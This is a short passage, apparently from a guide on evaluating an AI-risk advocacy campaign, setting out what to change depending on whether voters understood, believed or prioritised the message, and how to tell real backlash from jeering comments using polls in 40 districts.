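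The rule should also include what to change. If people understood the message but did not believe it, the campaign could try a different speaker or better evidence. If they believed the message but didn't treat AI as a priority, the campaign could give them a specific vote to follow and a representative to call. Jeering comments under the advertisements would count as backlash only if more people in the 40 districts also called the warning absurd in the polls.
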